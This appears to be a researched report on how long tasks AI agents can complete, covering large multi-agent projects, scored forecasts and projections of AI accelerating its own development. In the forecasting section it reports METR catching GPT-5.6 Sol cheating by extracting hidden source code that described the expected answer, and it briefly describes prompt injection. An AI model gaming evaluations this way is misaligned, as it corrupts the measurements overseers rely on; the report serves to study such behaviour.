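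The argument for splitting therefore holds only where an agent's horizon is longer than this T, which varies enormously between projects of the same total length. The forecast's author broadly agreed, but wanted to cap the total labour at about a hundred times the usual amount, since an unlimited supply of workers would make the measure meaningless. The author also thought agents might become better than people at this sort of relay, because they already absorb a complicated situation very quickly from a clear written description.

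### Three large projects

By late 2026, teams of agents had finished several projects that would have taken people months or years, or that people had failed to finish. Three of the best documented are the compiler, an attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK, and a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

| Project | Agents | Time | Cost | What people did | How they checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
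| Compiler | 16 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Wrote the tests and found a way to divide the hardest part | Test suites and an existing compiler |
| HAWK attack | Several | About 60 hours | About $100,000 | Gave advice on project management | Ran the attack |
| Navier–Stokes proof | About 10,000 | 88 hours, plus 17 for checking | Millions of dollars | Chose versions of the problem, moved agents and passed ideas between groups | Proof-checking software |

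The compiler project comes closest to what the argument for splitting describes. Carlini's agents used nearly 2,000 sessions, and on average each cost about 10 dollars and added about 50 lines to the finished 100,000-line program. The method stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. Compiling the kernel was one giant task instead of hundreds of separate tests, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work.

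Carlini solved this by having GCC, a well-established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, while Claude's compiler handled the rest. If the kernel then failed to run, the fault was in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and each agent could look for faults in a different set of files. The agents did nearly all the programming, but a person worked out how to split the problem.

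The finished compiler could build Linux for three types of processor, though it relied on GCC for one stage of start-up on one of them. The code it produced ran more slowly than the code GCC produced with all optimisations switched off, and towards the end new features often broke old ones. Willison (2026) quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compiler tools. Lattner was generally impressed, and concluded that automating the writing of code makes design and judgement matter more. David Rein of METR notes in the Transcript Desk interview that the specification, the tests and the code of other compilers were all online, so the model had probably seen much of it before.

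HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that is meant to withstand quantum computers, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), a team of Claude Mythos Preview agents reduced the work needed to break its smallest version from about 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and gave advice such as how to keep track of ideas.

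Two agents found the attack's central idea together. One looked into it but rejected it too early, and the other worked out how to use it. The gain came from a second opinion, not from splitting the task into shorter pieces. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a commentary on a cryptography blog, points out that the attack extends well-known tools and needs no fundamentally new mathematics.

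The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how its researchers gave different versions of the question to different groups of agents. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution, and used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, so the agents were searching for a way to prove the result as well as dividing up the work.

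The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, perhaps as many as 13 million for each of the 10,000. They were hardly limited to short tasks, and they ran on a model stronger than any on sale, so the proof is little evidence of whether weaker agents could combine in the same way. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost 15 million dollars at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, of which 6.5 million would be for Navier–Stokes.

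It is also unclear how much of the method the agents found themselves. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on these equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, alleges that OpenAI heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work. Scientific American reports that the full solution used a similar method.

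In all three projects, people could easily check whether the agents had succeeded. Easy checking makes large teams worthwhile even when most of the agents fail. If each of 1,000 agents independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem, at least one will succeed 63% of the time. The user needs a reliable check to pick out the correct answer, because the agents that fail will also give confident answers.

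A check that gives partial scores helps still more, because agents can keep any change that raises the score. Barnes says in the same interview that METR is most confident of long horizons on such "hill-climbable" tasks. One example is copying software, where the score is the share of tests passed. She is less sure how far the ability extends to work that takes a lot of effort to verify.

Anthropic's other result from the same summer shows how hard it can be to check an agent's work. Claude improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, also for about $100,000. HAWK's attackers could run their attack to see that it worked, but nobody can run the attack on AES because it would need about 2^105 specially chosen messages. Claude found it in a week, and two researchers then spent nearly a month convincing themselves it was correct.

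## How have earlier predictions about long tasks turned out?

Optimists and sceptics have both made predictions about agents with dates attached, and by December 2026 many can be compared with events.

### Three forecasters in November 2023

About seven months after Auto-GPT appeared, three forecasters debated the future of AI in a written dialogue that Oliver Habryka hosted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Each gave a median estimate of how many years it would take before AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, said four. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, said 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch said 40. Even the earliest of these dates is still a year away, but each forecaster also said what they expected of agents.

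Kokotajlo expected developers to train models mainly on short tasks and add a little training on long ones. He guessed that a hundred million tasks lasting a million seconds each (about twelve days) might be enough for every hundred trillion examples of predicting the next moment. He thought agents would keep making errors but would notice and recover from enough of them to make progress.

Cotra agreed about the method but expected it to take more computing and more tinkering. Models were poor at learning new things from the text in front of them, and she thought this was related to early agents' failures at jobs like setting up a Bitcoin wallet. She compared the AI she expected to a grizzly bear that catches salmon by instinct, because it would be very good at the coding it had trained for but slow to pick up anything else.

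Erdil thought that in ten years agents might still lose coherence over long chains of thought, fail to debug complicated code and lack a feel for promising research directions.

Kokotajlo and Cotra were right about the method, at least in software, where agents trained mostly on short tasks now manage long ones. The first two weaknesses Erdil identified have shrunk much faster than he allowed for. The third remains, since OpenAI's researchers still think they choose ideas better than their agents do.

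Erdil also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and earn money. He guessed that AI might reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and it took less than two. He expected a single AI company to earn about 30 billion dollars a year after ten years, but a reader calculated in early 2025 that OpenAI was on course to do so in 2026. Erdil found the revenue point especially persuasive and cut his median from 40 years to 30. He did not cut it further because he thought agents' ability to stay coherent over long tasks was still improving at the pace he had expected.

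### Cotra's correction

In a comment on the dialogue about a year later, Cotra wrote that performance on tasks of a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected. She had been funding tests of agents on work that takes an expert between 15 minutes and a few hours. She had expected agents to take two or three years to solve nearly all of it, because AI systems had taken about two and a half years to do so on an earlier test of mathematics problems. She had also expected that by the end of 2024 agents would do half-hour tasks reliably and struggle with tasks longer than an hour. Instead, they seemed likely to solve nearly everything in the tests within a year and a half.

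She was right about the direction but probably overcorrected. She wrote that agents could already do self-contained programming tasks that take experts several hours, when METR's best measured horizon was about 40 minutes. She also expected agents to exhaust SWE-bench Verified, among other tests, by early 2025, but they still scored only about 75% on it that August, according to a comment in *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a discussion thread that followed METR's results.

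Cotra had made the opposite mistake about everyday use. She had expected a product that could book flights, reserve restaurants and do simple shopping well enough for her to use it before agents could handle hour-long coding tasks. The coding came first, and she was still getting almost no use out of agents herself. Kokotajlo replied that he had never expected assistants so early. In 2021, he had forecast that the age of the AI assistant would begin in 2026.

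### Kokotajlo's six stages

During the dialogue, Kokotajlo also sketched a fast route to AGI, meaning AI that matches people at almost everything. The three then said how likely they would think AGI by 2027 if they saw each stage happen:

| Stage | Date in the sketch | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | November 2023 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A bigger model that can use a screen, mouse and keyboard | Early 2024 | 50% | 28% | 6% |
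| 2. A general assistant that can work in the background | Third quarter of 2024 | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3. A better model and scaffold, decent at some new games | Early 2025 | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Agents that millions treat as a coworker | Third quarter of 2025 | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. AI does nearly all the research at one company | Early 2026 | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Superintelligence | Third quarter of 2026 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

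Kokotajlo later stressed that this was a thought experiment. His median for AGI was 2027, so he actually expected the same events to be spread over another year or two.

The first stages came true late. Looking back in 2026, Erdil dated the second to the spring of 2025 and the third to the end of that year, which made them roughly three quarters of a year late. The fourth is harder to judge because it had two parts. The first was that people would give agents their passwords and let them handle shopping and other chores, and the second was that researchers at AI companies would become about twice as productive. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, which is roughly what the second part would lead to, though a company's rate of progress is not the same as its researchers' productivity. There is much less evidence for the first part.

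The fifth stage had not arrived by October 2026, when OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the sixth hasn't arrived either.

Erdil had warned that the stages were too vague to score, and he was right. In 2026 Kokotajlo thought the world was at roughly stage 4, which by his own numbers should have made him 90% confident of AGI by 2027. A reader pointed out that none of the three seemed as confident as their numbers implied. Erdil said he must have had something more impressive in mind for stage 4 when he gave it 30%.

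### A junior engineer's day

In his May 2025 conversation with Patel, Sholto Douglas made a prediction that is easier to check. He said that some time between the end of 2025 and May 2026, software agents would do close to a junior engineer's day of work, "or a couple of hours of quite competent, independent work".

He reasoned that reinforcement learning had finally begun to work on language models. When given a clear signal of success, it had already brought them to expert level in programming contests and mathematics. He argued that models had shown they could handle difficult problems but not yet long ones.

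On METR's tests, his prediction came true months before his deadline. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about twelve in February 2026. METR's testers were experienced, so a junior engineer would probably have needed longer for the same tasks. But those figures are for a 50% success rate. At 80%, Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about an hour.

For real work, the date Douglas predicted was too early. In March 2026, two months before his deadline, OpenAI's agents finished 23% of research tasks of two to four hours and 13% of those of four to eight hours. By October both figures had at least doubled, so he may have been wrong by about a year on real work. He also said that agents were worse than he had expected at using a computer through its screen, and called this a temporary lapse.

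### A bear case from March 2025

In *A Bear Case*, published in March 2025, the sceptic Thane Ruthenis argued that no known way of improving language models would lead to AGI. He was about 80% confident in this view and expected the alternatives to look much less likely by the end of the year.

He argued that genuine agency means staying on target after a task has grown far more complicated than anything the agent had memorised at the start. He thought models were still as bad at this as GPT-3.5, and that their larger stock of memorised patterns only hid the weakness for longer. He also argued that if models had even rudimentary autonomy, the crude Auto-GPT programs of 2023 would have brought it out, so developers' need for ever more elaborate scaffolds was strong evidence that they had none.

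The claim about agency has held up poorly. On METR's tasks, GPT-3.5 had a time horizon of 36 seconds, and by the end of 2025 the best agents had one of several hours. Ruthenis had already objected that METR's tasks are much tidier than real ones. That is true, but OpenAI's agents also doubled their success on tasks its own researchers needed done. The argument from Auto-GPT was weak because it relied on the assumption that a scaffold could draw out only what a model already had. Developers have since trained models specifically to act as agents, and no scaffold from 2023 could show what that training would add.

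His point about complexity still has some merit. Once Carlini's agents had written most of their 100,000-line compiler, new features often broke old ones. But no one would have expected a model no better at agency than GPT-3.5 to manage a project anywhere near that size.

Ruthenis also doubted that longer reasoning would solve mathematics, and wrote that if it did, the rest of his predictions might be invalid. "Solve" is vague, and many famous problems are still open, but the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is the sort of result he thought unlikely.

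He was much more accurate in predicting that reinforcement learning would not help much outside fields where answers are easy to check. Newsroom America reported that in METR's November 2026 update, models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gains in coding and mathematics were much larger. But he went too far in predicting that agents would reliably fail outside the settings they had trained in, since researchers at OpenAI now use them for analysis and communication as well as code.

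Another sceptic, writing after METR published its chart, was more careful, predicting that METR's trend might well continue until agents could beat its eight-hour tests within 21 months, but that the length of task agents managed in real work would grow more slowly. Agents beat the eight-hour tests sooner than that. How much slower growth has been in real work depends on the success rate required. At 50%, the length of research task OpenAI's agents managed doubled in about five months, not much slower than in tests, but at 80% it barely grew.

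### Narayanan on reliability

Arvind Narayanan told Cotra in their April 2025 Asterisk conversation that he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing alone could make agents reliable. He recalled that when GPT-4 came out, people expected working personal assistants within a week because they thought only capability was missing. Developers then ran into unreliability, missing context, high costs and prompt injection, in which a web page or message contains hidden instructions that hijack the agent. He said he would greatly change his view if developers overcame all these barriers within one to two years, even for a single application.

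Cotra, by contrast, doubted that developers would need ever more data for each job to make models extremely reliable. Models were already superhuman at some tasks but below human level at noticing their own errors and at learning from few examples. She argued that reliability might follow if those two abilities reached human level.

Narayanan's two years end in April 2027, and software is the application most likely to meet his test. Software agents now finish much longer tasks and correct their mistakes better than GPT-4 did, which fits Cotra's diagnosis. But the near-standstill at an 80% success rate inside OpenAI suggests that they are still unreliable.

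Narayanan's claim about computing is difficult to score because nobody agreed what would count as a new idea. Reinforcement learning on reasoning was fairly new in early 2025, but much of the later progress came from doing more of it. Douglas told Patel that OpenAI had used ten times as much computing for o3 as for o1. Doing more of it has let agents manage much longer tasks at a 50% success rate, which Narayanan's claim gave little reason to expect. It has helped much less at the higher success rates he was talking about.

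Companies reacted to the longer horizons much as he would have predicted. In May 2026, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at around 16 hours, the longest its tests could measure. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, in the newsletter Faster, Please, argued that the record alone would not persuade American companies to hand over control.

### What AI 2027 expected of 2025

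In April 2025, Kokotajlo and co-authors published a much more detailed scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. In it, the agents of mid-2025 stumble, and companies advertise them as personal assistants that can do things like order a burrito. That was a fair description of 2025, when Karpathy and others still complained that agents didn't work well enough to use.

The scenario's numbers were too high. In the scenario, agents solved 85% of SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. Real agents solved about 64% when the scenario came out and about 75% that August, a little over half the expected gain. A simplified curve on the project's chart also put the 80% horizon at about four hours by the end of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 27 minutes that November, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about an hour in February 2026. Getting from one hour to four takes two more doublings. At the rate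 METR has measured for the 80% horizon, one doubling every 5.3 months, agents would reach four hours around the end of 2026, a year later than the curve showed.

Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, agreed in August 2025 that things were going slower than the scenario. He accepted that it was fair to judge the team on the chart, but said GPT-5's result did not strongly contradict the fuller model behind it. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, he said the scenario's dates had been close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that this median had moved later by the time they published. The team still saw 2027, the year they had picked for the story, as one of the most likely. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely single year and still think the event will probably come later.

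One commenter in the thread that tdko kept had noticed the shortfall but then made the opposite mistake, underestimating growth. The commenter had predicted that horizons would fall behind even the older, slower trend before agents reached tasks of 8 to 16 hours. When METR measured Claude Sonnet 4.5 at under two hours in October 2025, behind GPT-5, the commenter took this as a sign that growth was levelling off, while admitting that new results might soon prove otherwise. The older trend, a doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour, would have given about 3.3 hours by February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, and even the low end of its range was above 5 hours.

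### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best horizon on METR's software tasks would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. She put a 20% chance on less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance on more than about 40. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019. If that rate continued, the best horizon would be somewhat under 20 hours at the end of the year, and she added a few hours because growth seemed to have sped up recently.

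By the time Cotra published a correction on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, on 5 March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already been measured at 12 hours, half of the 24 she had predicted. She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, but noted that the model had solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that were longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. She wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress, and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

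Getting from 12 hours to 100 by the end of the year would take about three doublings, or one every three and a half months. Nobody can properly check either forecast, because METR's original tests can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Still, the January forecast was probably too low. Ending the year at 24 hours would mean only one doubling after February, which is slower than the seven-month trend she had already judged too cautious.

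Cotra had underestimated agents' progress twice in little more than a year, each time by assuming that a reasonable historical rate would continue. She published her range as well as her central guess, as sceptics of such forecasts often ask. The range shows that the February result surprised her, since agents reached in weeks what she had thought would take many months.

### Did growth slow down in 2026?

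By contrast, another forecast from early 2026 predicted a slowdown. Its author estimated that horizons had grown about tenfold a year since 2024, doubling every three and a half months, and expected the doubling time to return to seven months by the end of 2026 or during 2027. The author reasoned that AI companies could cheaply multiply the computing they used for reinforcement learning while it was only a small part of their total. Once it became a large part, they could expand it only as fast as the total grew.

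Checking the prediction requires the latest doubling time, but the available figures differ. METR's January update, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), gives 131 days for models released since 2023. Newsroom America, summarising the original chart in November, gives four months. OpenAI's internal figures imply a doubling time of about five months between March and October 2026, for research work rather than tests. All are shorter than seven months, but the first two mostly describe progress before 2026.

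The old tests can't show whether the slowdown has begun. If horizons had doubled every seven months since February, the longest would be about 35 hours by the end of December. If they had doubled every 131 days, it would be nearly 70. Both are far above 16 hours, the point at which METR's measurements stop being reliable. ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time is robust doesn't show whether growth has slowed either, since it concerns errors in the human times for the same tasks. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues still called the improvement rapid and found some capabilities growing exponentially, which is evidence against a sharp slowdown. A moderate one in 2026 remains possible, and the forecast runs until 2027.

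### The mistakes people keep making

Forecasters have most often underestimated how long a task agents would manage in tests, and expected people to start using agents for ordinary chores sooner than they did. Cotra made both mistakes at the same time. She had already noticed the second in the 2023 dialogue, when she said she had been consistently wrong since 2020 about how well impressive lab results would turn into economic value.

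The two errors have different causes. People who forecast test results tend to extend the average rate of progress from many past years, which is too slow when developers find a better way to train agents. People who forecast everyday use tend to assume that a product will soon follow a demonstration. Kokotajlo admitted in the dialogue that he had similarly assumed at least one AI company would promptly take the fastest route to AGI, and had found that companies moved more slowly.

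Earlier predictions have been wrong in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress on test results than occurred, because it expected growth to speed up more than it did. AI revenue grew faster than Erdil predicted, which shows that AI can earn a great deal of money while agents are still poor at booking flights.

Kokotajlo and Erdil later agreed on a way to check whether AI's ability in tests becomes useful to someone outside software. Kokotajlo, a philosopher who doesn't write code, has many ideas for machine-learning experiments, and they will see when AI assistants let him run most of them without engineers. In 2025 Kokotajlo thought this would probably happen within four years, and Erdil thought it probably would not happen within 15. Erdil has since moved some way towards Kokotajlo's view. He wrote in 2026 that since about the end of 2025 he had felt comfortable letting AI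 write code without checking all of it.

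## How long until agents can do work that takes people weeks or months?

Most forecasts of longer tasks start by extending METR's trend. If the time horizon of the best agents keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches a given length is

months = D × log₂(target / start)

where D is the doubling time in months. A working month is about 167 hours, a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year. In May 2026 METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at around 16 hours, the longest its tests could then measure reliably. A month is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings. That would take about 12 months at a doubling every 3.6 months, 15 months at one every 4.3 months (METR's estimate for models released since 2023) and 24 months at METR's original estimate of one every seven.

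METR's longer tests have since produced a newer result. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The table treats this as a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026. It also includes an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, from *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (Blockchain.News).

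| Starting horizon | Target | Doubling every 3.6 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50%, May 2026 | Month | May 2027 | July 2027 | April 2028 |
| 40 hours at 50%, November 2026 | Month | July 2027 | August 2027 | February 2028 |
| 3.1 hours at 80%, May 2026 | Month | January 2028 | May 2028 | September 2029 |
| 16 hours at 50%, May 2026 | Year | June 2028 | November 2028 | May 2030 |
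| 40 hours at 50%, November 2026 | Year | July 2028 | November 2028 | March 2030 |
| 3.1 hours at 80%, May 2026 | Year | February 2029 | September 2029 | October 2031 |

Using the November reading instead of the May one moves the 50% dates by less than three months, even though the two readings come from different sets of tasks. If the starting horizon is wrong by a factor of two, the date shifts by only one doubling time. An error in the doubling time matters more the further ahead the target is, so the columns differ much more for year-long tasks than for month-long ones.

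Requiring 80% success delays a month-long horizon by 8 to 17 months. The delay may be longer, because 80% horizons have doubled only every 5.3 months. At that rate, agents would reach an 80% horizon of one month in November 2028 and one year in June 2030.

Some measurements are too uncertain to use as a starting point. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these estimates robust. If the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, agents would reach month-long tasks in November 2027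 by the lowest estimate and in December 2026 by the middle one, and would already have passed them by the highest.

The dates above apply to the kind of task METR uses, which a capable newcomer could do from written instructions and a computer could mostly score. OpenAI's internal success rates on its own research imply a horizon of about 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling roughly every five months. The same formula gives a month-long horizon in May 2029, almost two years later than on METR's tests.

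Researchers may be unable to confirm a year-long horizon when agents reach it. At $75 an hour, timing four people on one month-long task would cost about $50,000, and timing them on a year-long task would cost about $600,000. The year-long test would also take a year, and horizons would grow about sevenfold in that time if they doubled every 4.3 months.

### Must the curve steepen?

Some forecasters expect growth to be faster than exponential. Their main argument is that an agent that could do every task a skilled person can do, however long, would have no finite horizon, because there would be no task length at which it failed half the time. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so if anyone builds such an agent, growth must become faster than exponential at some point before then.

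Each doubling of project length may require less new ability than the one before. An agent that can run a six-week project has already learned to plan, keep notes and catch its own mistakes, and a six-month project needs mostly the same skills. This argument is weaker for projects that depend on local knowledge, because someone in their sixth month uses facts that nobody knew in the sixth week.

Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and a first doubling of 4.3 months. All the doublings that will ever happen then add up to

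4.3 / 0.1 = 43 months

so the horizon becomes infinite in June 2030. Yet the agent would reach a month after 8.4 months, compared with 8.9 on the plain exponential, and a year after 19 months, compared with 24. The two curves are almost the same over the range that matters first.

This is also why the data can't easily settle the question. After 8.9 months, the steepening curve would reach about 183 hours and the exponential 167. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, so a 10% difference would be undetectable. Moss similarly argued that METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories.

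METR preferred an exponential to a hyperbola based on models released up to March 2025, before most of the recent fast growth. In April 2026, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Epoch found acceleration in three of the measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A single improvement in training method could produce a faster exponential from then on, or a burst that fades, so this acceleration doesn't show that growth will keep getting faster.

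The opposite possibility, that growth follows an S-curve and levels off, is just as hard to test. METR notes that when only the early part of such a curve is available, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where it will flatten.

The argument from unlimited horizons also matters less in practice than it seems to. A 40-year career is about 80,000 hours, which is 11 doublings from a working week. If each doubling takes 4.3 months, agents would reach career-length tasks in October 2030 without any steepening of the curve. If each takes seven months, they would reach them in 2033. So for planning the next decade, whether the curve steepens matters less than whether the present rate will last.

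### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The best evidence that the rate could rise comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff examined internal data and interviewed researchers to find out whether AI was accelerating the company's research. They compared models over time using AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main result, which is that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

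Including unreleased models changes this figure. Mowshowitz accepts that, on public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic took a single step up with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Three internal models that finished training between July and October make that harder to believe.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Rodriguez, METR also thought that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's own use of AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. By that estimate, if Anthropic is moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

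The public evidence for the 80% is weaker than readers might expect from such a high number. The acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from end to end under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

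A twelvefold gain for individuals and a twofold gain for the company can both be true. If half the time on a project is spent waiting for experiments to run, speeding up the other half 12 times makes the whole project only 1.85 times faster. But people are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR itself found these reports hard to interpret.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the gain from code instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. In a simple model, output is multiplied by 8^s, where s is coding's share of the value of the work, so output doubles if s is a third. The result depends most on the assumption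 that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold and the gain in output falls to 1.6-fold. Kwa says others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, and he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR was free to publish its conclusions and said that Anthropic's public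 risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Toby Ord offered the strongest objection to the public evidence. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he estimated from the scores that progress was about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic had redacted. That is a fair account of METR's position, but readers have to trust evidence they can't see.

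METR listed its own reasons for doubt, which uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German. The index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make its recent progress look faster by comparison. However, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated AI's real-world effect.

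Nobody knows how to convert a rise in index scores into longer tasks. If a 1.9-fold speed-up in index scores meant that task length also grew 1.9 times as fast, its doubling time would fall from 4.3 months to 2.3, and agents would go from week-long tasks to month-long ones by April 2027 and year-long ones by December 2027. Ord's figure of a 1.4-fold speed-up would give a doubling time of about three months. METR's latest reported doubling time, 3.6 months, is longer than either, although it covers only public models, which lag behind the ones Anthropic uses internally.

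Whether the acceleration can sustain itself depends on how much each doubling of ability speeds up research and how much more research the next doubling takes. Suppose each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast, but the next one takes 1.3 times as much research. Then each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and progress keeps accelerating. If the next doubling takes 1.7 times as much research, each one takes 13% longer than the last, and progress slows. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay that METR published in July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham asked which case is more likely. METR's study of Anthropic found no strong diminishing returns and no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year. METR added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information.

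### What could slow the growth

Computing power is the limit that forecasters discuss most. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's supply of AI computing grew a thousandfold between the start of 2022 and the spring of 2026. Some of this growth came from existing factories, which were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and could switch to AI chips. Once AI takes most of that capacity, supply can grow only as fast as companies build new factories and power plants.

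Time horizons grew by almost the same factor over nearly the same period, rising 1,200-fold from 36 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. This may be a coincidence, since many other things grew too, but it is a reason to take a slowdown in computing seriously. Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker have studied how such a slowdown would affect time horizons.

The effect of slower growth in computing depends on where progress comes from. If the length of tasks agents can do doubles every 4.3 months, and computing and better algorithms have contributed equally, halving the growth of computing would lengthen the doubling time to 5.7 months. Agents would then go from week-long to month-long tasks by November 2027. But researchers also need computing for experiments to find better algorithms. If algorithmic progress halves as well, the doubling time becomes 8.6 months, and agents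 reach month-long tasks in May 2028 and year-long tasks in December 2030.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued in December 2026 that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. He gave figures in a reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had proposed that companies agree on a speed limit based on pretraining loss. This is a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training, so a lower loss is better. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the numbers:

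| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models predicted text about equally well, but o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o because OpenAI had trained it further with reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored below o1. Kaplan also said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer.

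This makes it less likely that a shortage of computing for training runs would stop progress soon. It is weaker evidence about experiments, and Kaplan still thinks computing may be the most important resource for AI research. Reinforcement learning could run short of it too, which is why *METR time horizons now 10x year* expected time horizons to go back to doubling every seven months. A company that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can multiply that tenfold and raise the total by only 9%, but one that already spends half would have to raise the total 5.5-fold. If horizons double every seven months, they would reach a month in early 2028.

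Training agents on long tasks is also slow. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person still needs almost 17 hours to attempt a month-long task once and 200 hours to attempt a year-long one. Developers can run many attempts in parallel, but a model that updates after each batch can complete only about 43 rounds a month on month-long tasks, or three or four on year-long ones. Developers can avoid this delay only if practice on shorter tasks carries over to longer ones. In small models, it did for some skills but not for others.

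AI companies could also choose to slow down. On 12 September 2026, during METR's study, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Amodei published a second essay in early December, which proposed legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own. Kaplan suggested several alternatives to a limit on pretraining loss, including a wait before a company uses a new frontier model internally to build the next one.

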